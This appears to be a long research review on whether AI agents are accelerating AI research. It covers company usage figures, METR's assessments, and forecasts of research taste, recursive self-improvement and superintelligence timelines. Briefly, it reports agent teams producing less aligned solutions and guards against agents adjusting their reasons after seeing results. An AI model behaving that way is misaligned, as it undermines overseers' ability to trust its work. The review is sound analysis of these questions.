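Mixing different models might help, but the evidence is limited. In a small web-research test by Kim and colleagues, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams without a coordinator gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. The test used 2025 models and didn't measure whether different models catch each other's mistakes. In a separate study, Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents.

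### Working with people

Agents that work in a human team also have to explain what they did. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the research organization Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced about 200 code submissions full of jargon. Researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. Wen and colleagues, however, spent far less effort checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. Chen and colleagues required a short paper on each method before any results were in, so that an agent could not adjust its reasons afterwards.

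Whether a team of agents is worthwhile may also depend on whether the agents work with people. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that earlier rules about team size came from tests without a user, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes using several agents to serve users.

No controlled study seems to have followed a real ML research team through a whole project while agents joined it, replaced some of its members or competed with it. The Anthropic studies involved two researchers who tuned known methods and 28 who wrote proposals without testing them. There is also evidence from how companies supervise their agents, but it has no control group.

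The experiments with agents also left out two of the hardest parts of running a research group. In the August study, every method got the same half hour on one chip, so no agent had to argue that its experiment deserved more computing than a colleague's. A leaderboard ranked the methods, so the agents never had to settle a disagreement without a score.

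## What researchers and AI companies report about their own work

AI companies can watch how their own research groups use agents on real projects, where people choose the problems and no program scores the result. They publish some of what they find as usage records, staff surveys and small tests. This evidence covers parts of research that benchmarks leave out, but the companies sell the models and decide which figures to release.

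### What researchers expected in 2024

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers and engineers how they divided their work and how much of it AI might take over within five years. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large AI companies. The rest came from universities, open-source projects and a start-up.

Eight researchers described their work as a cycle of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and analyzing the result, along with reading other people's work and talking to colleagues. They spent little time specifically on choosing a direction and far more on engineering and debugging, but six of the eight stressed how much depended on the choice of direction.

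All eight expected AI to take over implementation, such as writing and debugging code, during those five years. They thought forming hypotheses and analyzing results would take longer to automate, because both require careful reasoning about something new.

The eight participants disagreed about how far automation would go. Two expected agents to carry out whole experiments from a plain-language description, which might automate half or more of their work. Two expected only modest help, and the other four were in between. One participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

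Participants disagreed partly about whether researchers can delegate coding to an agent and still do the thinking themselves. One argued that anyone doing something new should write the code personally, because writing it reveals all the decisions involved, which the researcher needs to remember when something goes wrong. Others worried that checking an unreliable agent's work would use up the time it saved. Three thought that agents might need chips that a laboratory would rather use for experiments.

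The optimists' prediction about coding has largely come true, in about two years instead of five. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, as of May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase. The prediction about hypotheses and analysis runs until 2029, and the companies' records give only an early indication of whether it will come true.

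### OpenAI's research intern

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On September 6, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded. It defines an intern as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

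The definition leaves problem selection to people and doesn't set a success rate. OpenAI also found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. That fits the definition, since human interns need help too, but it means the company could meet its goal with a system that rarely finishes a day's work alone.

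By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor in the research organization. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The 3.1 figure includes subagents, and it counts eight hours spent on a hopeless approach the same as eight hours that produce an improvement. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the scientific output. Experiments per experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had far more chips than in 2025, and more chips allow more experiments whether or not agents help.

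OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens. This doesn't show that models have little influence on planning, because Owen's participants also spent little time on it, and a model can change a project's direction with one sentence, whereas a day of debugging may produce millions of tokens without changing it.

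### The tasks that researchers hand over

Success rates are more informative than running time. In a November 2026 update to *Research acceleration*, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that agents working alone completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate rose from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The rates vary widely by kind of work. The table compares some of them with what Owen's participants had expected. It includes two broad categories, communication and analysis, with figures that TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* quotes from the same update. The two sets of categories match only approximately.

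| Work | Expectation in 2024 | Success without help, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Easier to automate | 79% |
| Communication | No clear prediction | 69% |
| Analysis | Harder to automate | 58% |
| Launching training runs | Unclear | 35% |
| Writing code for systems that serve models to users | Unclear | 25% |

The participants were right about monitoring. Surprisingly, agents succeed at analysis more than twice as often as at writing serving code. This may be because researchers give agents the routine part, such as comparing 20 runs and plotting the differences, and decide for themselves what the differences mean. Mistakes in an analysis are also easier to miss, because a wrong conclusion can look just like a right one, while broken serving code usually crashes or slows down.

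For its September report, OpenAI took tasks that researchers had given to coding agents, grouped them by how long a person would need, and had an AI classifier decide whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Research with an ambiguous result is probably the hardest to classify, so it is the most likely to be missing. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November critique of AI forecasts, OpenAI changed its method for that month.

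Under either method, the tasks start with a request from a researcher who has already made several decisions. Suppose she asks an agent to retrain a model with each Zulu document repeated four times and to report the error on every language. She has decided that Zulu is worth the effort, guessed that the model does poorly on it because Zulu text is scarce, and chosen the comparison and the measure of success. Even if the agent does everything she asked, the project may waste a month if she decided badly.

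Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that changes in this choice may explain part of the improvement. In a hypothetical example, agents complete 70% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and never get any better. If routine tasks grow from 22% of the total to 60%, the overall success rate still rises from 23% to 46%. OpenAI found that technical help and monitoring grew notably between January and August. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents did best at this kind of work in November, with a 72% success rate for answering technical questions. If researchers instead gave better models harder problems, the success rate would understate the improvement.

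### Where the ideas came from

OpenAI got its most direct evidence about hypothesis generation by asking researchers to say who had thought of the core ideas behind two recent models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every core idea they named. Models had helped implement those ideas.

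For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone, but it only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. But for both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

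These reports come from a small number of people judging their own contributions, and people tend to remember their own part in a conversation best. It is also hard to say who deserves credit for an idea that didn't work until someone changed it. Still, the researchers rely on these tools all day and had good reason to notice useful suggestions, and most of them reported that none of the core ideas came from the tools. Several also told OpenAI that agents lack research taste. One pretraining researcher agreed that people are still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

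The same researchers value the agents highly for other work. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organization what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The trade was hypothetical, so the exact percentages mean little. An agent can be worth that much to a team without contributing any ideas if the team already has more ideas than it has time to test.

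### Google DeepMind's figures

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI was not significantly speeding up AI's own progress, although it wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). That figure could include changes where someone corrected one line as well as those where someone designed the whole approach, so it is an upper limit on how often human judgment was essential. The other 12% may have been mostly small, routine changes.

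Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, sounded more confident in an interview published on November 29. The News International reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains. Both statements could be true. If progress from other sources had become harder, models could contribute a great deal to each new release without the releases improving any faster than before. But the interview is weaker evidence than the October statement, which came with figures.

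Naam used charts from Google and OpenAI to estimate how long a task can be before agents' success rate drops below 80%. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

Some of this gap arises because METR measures task length by timing skilled people who are new to the code, and who work much more slowly than its maintainers. Most of the rest may come from the messiness of real work, as Naam argues. An 80% standard is also strict. OpenAI's agents succeed close to half the time on tasks of two to four hours, and an agent that fails half the time can still be useful if its failures are easy to spot.

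### Anthropic's test of the next step

Anthropic has tested research judgment more directly. It searched records of sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It then showed various models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

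Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic cautions that this is not a fair contest between models and people, because it deliberately chose moments when the person could have done better. In another 127 cases where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

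A model's record in everyday work would depend on how often researchers take detours. If one step in four were a detour and the rest were strong, a model that had the better suggestion for 64% of detours and 20% of strong steps would have it 31% of the time overall. That could still be valuable to a researcher who can read the suggestion and ignore it, but it would be a poor record for an agent working alone.

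The judge also had information that the researcher's step had led to trouble, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so its flaws could go unnoticed. A Claude judge might also be biased toward the way Claude models reason, though the 20% result shows that any such bias has limits.

The improvement between models is better evidence than either score, because every model was tested on the same 129 moments. The rise of 13 percentage points is about twice the standard error for two separate samples of that size, so it is probably real. A person had already chosen the problem, so the test measured experimental taste, and only one decision at a time. In the shadow evaluations, agents made many reasonable small decisions but stuck with a poor overall plan.

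Anthropic's figures for "open-ended" work also need careful reading, because the company uses the term for problems without a clear specification, and these can still have a clear goal. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours with very little guidance. That takes skill in forming and testing hypotheses, but everyone involved knew that success meant stopping the crashes. Anthropic says its researchers are still better than Claude at choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognizing dead ends.

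### From more code to faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all suggest that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

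One difficulty is that people use code for less valuable work when it takes little effort to produce. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of planned labor.

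Staff estimates are even higher than the code counts. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research employees gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, users of the strongest internal model put the figure at around 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The October answers came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

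METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that, by October 2026, the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. So when employees feel 12 times as productive, the company's models may be improving only twice as fast. An employee who finishes coding in an hour may still have to wait for chips, a colleague's review or the end of a training run.

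METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration and left open how much came from AI. METR also acknowledged that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better, and that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to verify. A doubling on that index could therefore happen without the models or the people using them getting any better at choosing problems.

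Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He added that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

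Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors like to hear that a company is speeding up. OpenAI sells the coding agents whose usefulness it measures. But both companies also have reasons to play down self-improvement, which alarms regulators and the public, and both have published unfavorable results about their own models, such as OpenAI's 25% for serving code. Their interests probably affect which measurements they make and release more than they affect the results. A company that has found a good way to automate problem selection has a strong commercial reason not to describe it.

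### Whether discoveries are coming faster

If AI is speeding up research, more discoveries should appear in public. In August 2026, METR examined records from several fields and found that discoveries in software security had sped up sharply. People had reported six vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in all of 2025, and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up too, though METR found that harder to measure.

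A rise in reported vulnerabilities may overstate progress. Across all software, the number of reported vulnerabilities grew by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10%. Exploitation often comes months or years after discovery, so growth in exploited vulnerabilities may catch up. But of the 15 vulnerabilities in the data-transfer program cURL that METR could link to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating.

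METR found no clear acceleration in optimization, the field closest to everyday ML research. It looked at seven long-running records, including the CIFAR-10 speedrun and a similar contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI had contributed five improvements to the language-model contest, which accounted for a fairly small share of its progress. METR found this puzzling because in January 2026 another team had reported beating the best known results on all five optimization problems it tried, at very little cost.

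One of the seven records, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has since changed sharply. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered the best known value by only 0.0024, to about 2.37. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the true value is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Slow progress in the past can therefore be a poor guide to future progress. But the result is weak evidence about whether the other six records will follow, because a proof settled this question, whereas a new training method needs experiments.

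Some fields have sped up more than others, and METR suggests this may be because people spent more on AI in those fields, the problems suit models better, or the records are more complete. AI companies could also be hiding progress in ML, since they have good reason to keep better training methods secret. Outside researchers may not be able to make the same improvements with public models, given the limits Anthropic put on Claude Fable 5's help with AI research.

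## Would these abilities hold back AI progress if engineering were automated first?

Agents already write most of the code at the leading AI companies, yet public records in ML optimization show no clear acceleration. One possible reason is that the rest of the research now takes most of the time. Nobody can yet observe a laboratory where AI does all the engineering, so forecasters model one mathematically. This lets them work out what their assumptions imply and find arguments that only sound convincing in words. But the forecasts are no better than the models' inputs, and several of the most important inputs are guesses.

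### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, with 80 hours of engineering and 20 hours of judgment, such as choosing experiments and deciding what the results mean. If AI makes the engineering 100 times faster and the judgment takes as long as before, the project takes 0.8 + 20 = 20.8 hours. It is about 4.8 times faster. Amdahl's law gives the general formula. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the speedup of the whole is

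$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Even if the engineering took no time at all, the project would be only five times faster. Making the engineering 200 times faster instead of 100 would save another 24 minutes. Doubling the speed of the judgment would save 10 hours and make the project about 9.3 times faster than at the start.

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps of a project stay the same, but researchers can change how they work. A researcher who has to wait a week for each result thinks hard about which experiment to run, but if results arrive within an hour, she can try every plausible one. Suppose a project would take her 80 hours of engineering and 20 hours of judgment, and trying everything saves 10 hours of judgment but adds 100 hours of engineering. If agents do the engineering 100 times faster, they finish all 180 hours of it in 1.8 hours. The project then takes 11.8 hours instead of 100,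 which is about 8.5 times faster, although she thinks no faster than before.

Economists call this substitution, and their forecasts depend heavily on how much of it they assume. A common formula, Cobb–Douglas, would make research output proportional to $E^{0.8} J^{0.2}$, where $E$ is the amount of engineering and $J$ the amount of judgment. Multiplying $E$ by 100 then multiplies output by about 40, compared with 4.8 under Amdahl's law. Nobody has measured which formula better describes research judgment. Extra experiments can probably replace some of the thought put into designing them, if there are enough chips. They are a poor substitute for problem selection, because the researcher can't learn from experiments on Zulu, however many she runs, whether Zulu deserves a month of her time.

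Amdahl's law also counts only the hours that judgment takes, not the work that a bad decision can waste.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, developed by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, treats research taste as multiplying the value of every experiment. It first forecasts when AI will automate coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model then forecasts how long AI will take to match the taste of the best researchers, and how quickly AI might then reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at almost every intellectual task. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down.

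In simplified form, research effort is

$$R = T \times X$$

where $X$ is the amount of experimentation that a laboratory gets from its chips and its coding labor, and $T$ is its taste. Doubling $T$ has the same effect as doubling the amount of experimentation. Faster coding also raises $X$, but by less and less, because the chips become the limit. Once AI has automated coding, much of any further acceleration has to come from taste.

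The median researcher has a taste $T$ of 1. In the original version, a top researcher (about one in a thousand) has a taste of 3.7, which the developers had raised to about 4 by mid-2026. The top researcher is about three standard deviations above the median, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. The developers apply the same rule to AI, so a system three times as far above the median as the top researcher would have a taste of 3.7³, or about 50. It would make about 50 times as much progress as a median researcher from the same experiments.

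Nobody has seen a researcher like that, and the rule may fail well before this point. If a laboratory can run only ten experiments, even perfect judgment can do no better than choose the best ten available, and these may not be 50 times as valuable as an ordinary selection. The developers include a ceiling on taste, which slows its growth at high levels. They also have a survey of 12 people whose answers fit a constant factor within the human range, but the respondents had no experience of anything beyond it. TasteVal provides a little evidence beyond the human range. Its best model needed less than half as much computing as the best expert attempts on seven of the eight tasks, but each task ran on a single chip.

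Another objection is that the AI Futures Model gives too little weight to the researchers who set a laboratory's direction. In the model, AI replaces the people it surpasses, and the laboratory's taste is the average over everyone who remains. In a laboratory of 1,000 people, three top researchers who each have a taste of 3.7 contribute about 1% of the total. If those three choose the direction for everyone else, their influence is much larger. AI with average taste would then add little, while AI that surpassed the top three could improve the whole laboratory's work at once. The developers accept that a simple average is crude and say they ran out of time to change it. A better version would have to track how much computing power each person or AI controls, and allow for people and AI noticing different things.

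### Can better taste sustain its own growth?

AI with better taste finds better algorithms, which produce AI with better taste still. Meanwhile, the easy discoveries run out. If $S$ is the efficiency of a laboratory's software and $X$ stays fixed, the AI Futures Model gives the growth rate of $S$ as

$$g = \frac{T X}{S^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If taste grows as $S^m$, then $g$ is proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$. With $m$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.8, doubling the software's efficiency makes research about 1.7 times harder but doubles taste, so growth speeds up by 15%. With $m$ = 0.5 it slows down by about 19%. The developers call the first case a taste-only singularity. Each doubling comes sooner than the last, with no new chips and no further improvement in coding, until taste approaches its ceiling.

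With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 version produced a taste-only singularity in 38% of simulations. At the median settings, each doubling of the speedup from AI took about 20% longer than the one before. The crucial input was how quickly AI's taste improves. The developers had no direct measurements of this, so they estimated it from how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other skills.

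Jaffe and Sherburn replaced this estimate with the recent trend from TasteVal. They measured general progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points, compared with about 8 points per doubling of taste in Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings.

| Result of 10,000 simulations | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
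|---|---|---|
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | Mid-2030 (2030.5) | Late 2028 (2028.9) |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn describe these results as naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. The calculation assumes the recent trend continues and holds in large-scale research. The 95% interval for the trend runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, so TasteVal doesn't rule out Kokotajlo's original figure of 8. The choice of measure also matters, because models' final scores on the same tasks rose far more slowly than the compute multiplier, with no clear acceleration.

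The calculation also assumes that the unmeasured parts of taste, above all problem selection, improve as quickly as experimental taste. Suppose instead that experimental taste and problem selection count equally, and that overall taste improves at the average of their rates. If problem selection doubled only every 15.7 points, TasteVal's rate before GPT-5.2, overall taste would double every 7.1 points. If problem selection did not improve at all, overall taste would double every 9.2 points, which is slower than Kokotajlo assumed, and most of the change in the forecast would disappear.

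There is little evidence that AI is improving as quickly at choosing research problems as at skills it can practice against a score. Newer AI models did no better than older ones at predicting experts' preferences on TASTE, and in political science they improved much more at designing studies than at choosing questions. Both tests depend on human judges who often disagreed, so they don't establish that problem selection is improving slowly either.

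### An economic model of self-improvement

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI would speed up its own progress even if companies stopped adding people and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their main calculation, it happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

The return to research, $r$, is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ to 1. They set $c$, which measures how much algorithmic improvement raises AI's capabilities, to 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute. The extra research effort from each ECI point, $e$, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have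 to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They estimate $e$ from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 ECI points since early 2025, when the benefit was probably close to zero. This gives $e = \ln 4 / 16$, or about 9% per ECI point. The reported gain is very likely too high, so the feedback was probably not self-sustaining over that period, though it seems to be getting stronger.

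The margin depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of yearly progress across the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold. If the tenfold estimate were right and research effort still only tripled, $r$ would be about 2.1. The threshold would then fall to about 7%, which today's 9% already exceeds. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

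Cunningham and colleagues left research taste for future work. Jaffe and Sherburn added experimental taste as a second way for better AI to speed up research, since it gets more from each chip used for experiments. A doubling every 4.6 points is equivalent to 15.1% more experimental computing per point. If $S_E$ is the share of research spending that goes to experiments and $S_K$ the share that goes to running AI researchers, their condition amounts to

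$$0.151\, S_E + \gamma\, S_K > 0.154$$

where $\gamma$ is how much the work of an AI researcher improves with each ECI point. Published estimates imply a value between 0.15 and 0.3. If spending is split equally between experiments and AI researchers, and $\gamma$ is 0.2, the left side is 0.176 and the acceleration sustains itself. If people receive a third of the money and the other two uses a third each, it is only 0.117. One 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model.

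The favorable result therefore requires a laboratory that spends nothing on human researchers, where AI already chooses the problems, runs the long projects and settles disagreements over chips. The calculation describes what might happen after AI acquires these abilities, but it can't show how long acquiring them will take.

Cunningham and colleagues also show how an acceleration could stall. Suppose that training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Once AI has cut that process's computing to nearly zero, the total has roughly halved, and further improvements to the process save very little. This is Amdahl's law applied to algorithms instead of researchers' hours. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as finding a new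 architecture. AI could then improve quickly at narrow, measurable tasks while its broader usefulness grew much more slowly.

### Running out of easy improvements

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them given enough time, while agents pick quickly but reach only the lower branches. If the agents can reach a share $\lambda$ of the apples, the share left on the tree is

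$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)\, e^{-r_H x_H}$$

where $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are how quickly each finds apples. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.4. However much a company spends on agents alone, 60% of the apples stay on the tree. A second agent speeds up the picking but can't reach any higher.

Under Amdahl's law, faster engineering speeds up research for as long as people keep working with the new tools. In the apple-picking model, by contrast, each new generation of agents brings a burst of improvements, and then progress returns to the human pace. Progress could still look smooth, because companies release new models often and human discoveries create new openings for agents. The process could also sustain itself if each generation's discoveries improved the next generation enough. Whether this happens depends on how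 many easy improvements remain, which nobody knows.

Cunningham and Shetty find some support in the contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People invented Muon, a new optimizer that cut training time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two early AI contributions saved about 1% each, one by replacing slow loops in the code and the other by combining two operations. In another project, an agent tried about 700 changes to a training setup over two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%.

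These examples date from early 2026 or before, and agents have since achieved more. Fable 5 cut the CIFAR-10 record by 7.6%, though by adapting a known technique. What agents achieve also isn't a direct measure of their taste. An agent may miss a deep idea because it can't think of it, because it dismisses it too soon, or because testing it would cost too much.

### A forecast without a separate term for taste

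A forecaster can leave taste out and still predict rapid progress. Thomas Kwa of METR did so in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). His model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and he calls most of the eight educated guesses. He assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and that this share rises along an S-shaped curve as AI improves but never reaches 100%. In the median simulation, the share passes 99% in late 2032.

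Kwa regards early research taste as an extension of the planning that coding already requires, and he ignores taste beyond the human level. He therefore treats judgment as one of the things AI learns as it becomes more capable. People keep working on whatever AI can't yet do, so Amdahl's law applies. At 99% automation, human labor is 100 times as productive. If the last 5% of tasks proved impossible to automate, it would never be more than 20 times as productive.

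Research needs chips as well as labor, so adding labor alone has a limited effect. Kwa combines labor and computing in a Cobb–Douglas formula that gives labor a small exponent. With a typical exponent of 0.2, multiplying labor by 100 raises research output only about 2.5 times. He still estimates 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, with growth in computing contributing more than growth in labor. His disagreement with the AI Futures Model is thus mostly about what happens after AI reaches the human level, when superhuman taste might make each chip far more productive.

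The forecasts share many of their weakest inputs:

| Input | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|
| Growth in the number of AI chips | Measured |
| Yearly progress in algorithms | Estimated from public models; estimates differ severalfold |
| Share of AI research spending that goes to running AI researchers | No public data |
| Extra research effort from each gain in capability | Surveys of AI company staff |
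| Rate at which experimental taste improves | TasteVal, on eight small tasks |
| Rate at which problem selection improves | Guess |
| Value of taste beyond the human range | Extrapolation from differences between people |

The forecasts can all be wrong about the same input, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Forecasters also change their dates quickly. AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 during the first quarter of 2026.

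### Does taste require experience?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, call poor performance on open-ended research an unresolved bottleneck. Their strongest argument is that bottlenecks are hard to see until people remove earlier ones. Few people realized how much AI companies would need good training environments for reinforcement learning, or power plants for data centers, until progress depended on them. A list of abilities that AI still lacks may therefore leave out the one that matters most in 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that progress might not require open-ended research, and they expect agents to keep speeding up narrow tasks. But they doubt that hill-climbing on such tasks will lead to explosive progress.

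In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a reason the limit might last. People know many things they can't fully explain, and scientists keep adding to this tacit knowledge as they watch their experiments. A language model has tacit knowledge too. When Lee gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay, it identified him as the author but couldn't point to anything specific that gave him away. But it acquired that knowledge in training, and its parameters stopped changing afterward. An agent on a long project relies on the text it can take in at once and on notes in files. Lee compares this to filling a job with a different temporary worker each week, who knows the profession but learns about the project only from a predecessor's notes. The notes can record that an experiment failed but can't easily convey a vague sense that something about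 the data was odd.

If Lee is right, more capable models will still struggle on long projects unless developers change how the models learn. The shadow evaluations are consistent with this, since the agents had good ideas at the start and worse ones as their results accumulated. The TasteVal results fit Lee's view less well, because newer models often kept improving their solutions after 30 hours of experiments. They evidently learned something useful from the results without any change to their parameters. But those projects were shorter, and each came with a score that the model could use to check its progress.

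Even if taste requires experience, a model could learn from the experience of others. Researchers learn partly from papers and colleagues, and AI companies could train models on logs of failed experiments or on interviews with their best researchers. They could also regularly retrain a model on what thousands of agents had learned, which is more than a person could absorb from colleagues. But taste becomes less reliable as methods change, so a model needs either a steady supply of new results or the ability to learn a lot from a few.

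Training data is much easier to collect for experimental taste than for problem selection. Mule and colleagues trained their model on about 10,000 pairs of ideas to predict leaderboard results. Agents running short experiments could produce that many results in days. A laboratory that finishes 200 major projects a year would need 50 years to collect 10,000 outcomes, and some projects take years to show their value. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer ranks taste as the stage of research where AI helps least and adds that nobody can rerun the history of technology in a training environment. Iyer also reports Neel Nanda's view that taste comes from training data and sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets from each example. This view explains why AI lacks taste today, but it also implies that developers can improve it.

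The best evidence that judgment will follow general capability is that models' compute multipliers on TasteVal have risen in step with their ECI scores, apparently without special training. Companies could also train for judgment directly. The models trained on leaderboards and citations show that this can work when there are many labeled examples, though neither study showed that the models would choose better projects. Experimental taste therefore seems likely to improve along with engineering or soon after it. This argument extends to problem selection only by analogy.

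### Could faster engineering be enough?

The AI researcher Daniel Paleka argues in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that companies can greatly speed up research while people still supply the research taste. He lists tasks that take up much of a researcher's time, such as turning instructions into code, checking for bugs, spotting odd data and watching experiments. Developers can build a reward for many of these tasks or train models to imitate what their own researchers type. With these tasks automated, each researcher gets results sooner and can try more ideas.

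Paleka's argument fits what the companies report. Their agents are best at work such as monitoring training runs, and researchers value them highly even though people still supply most of the core ideas. By the same argument, a poor result in a test of autonomous research is weak evidence of how fast a laboratory is moving. But people remain part of every cycle, so the time they spend thinking about each idea limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law), unless quick results let them spend less. Paleka describes combining people and AI as the better approach for now, and he expects laboratories eventually to train models on the whole path from idea to result.

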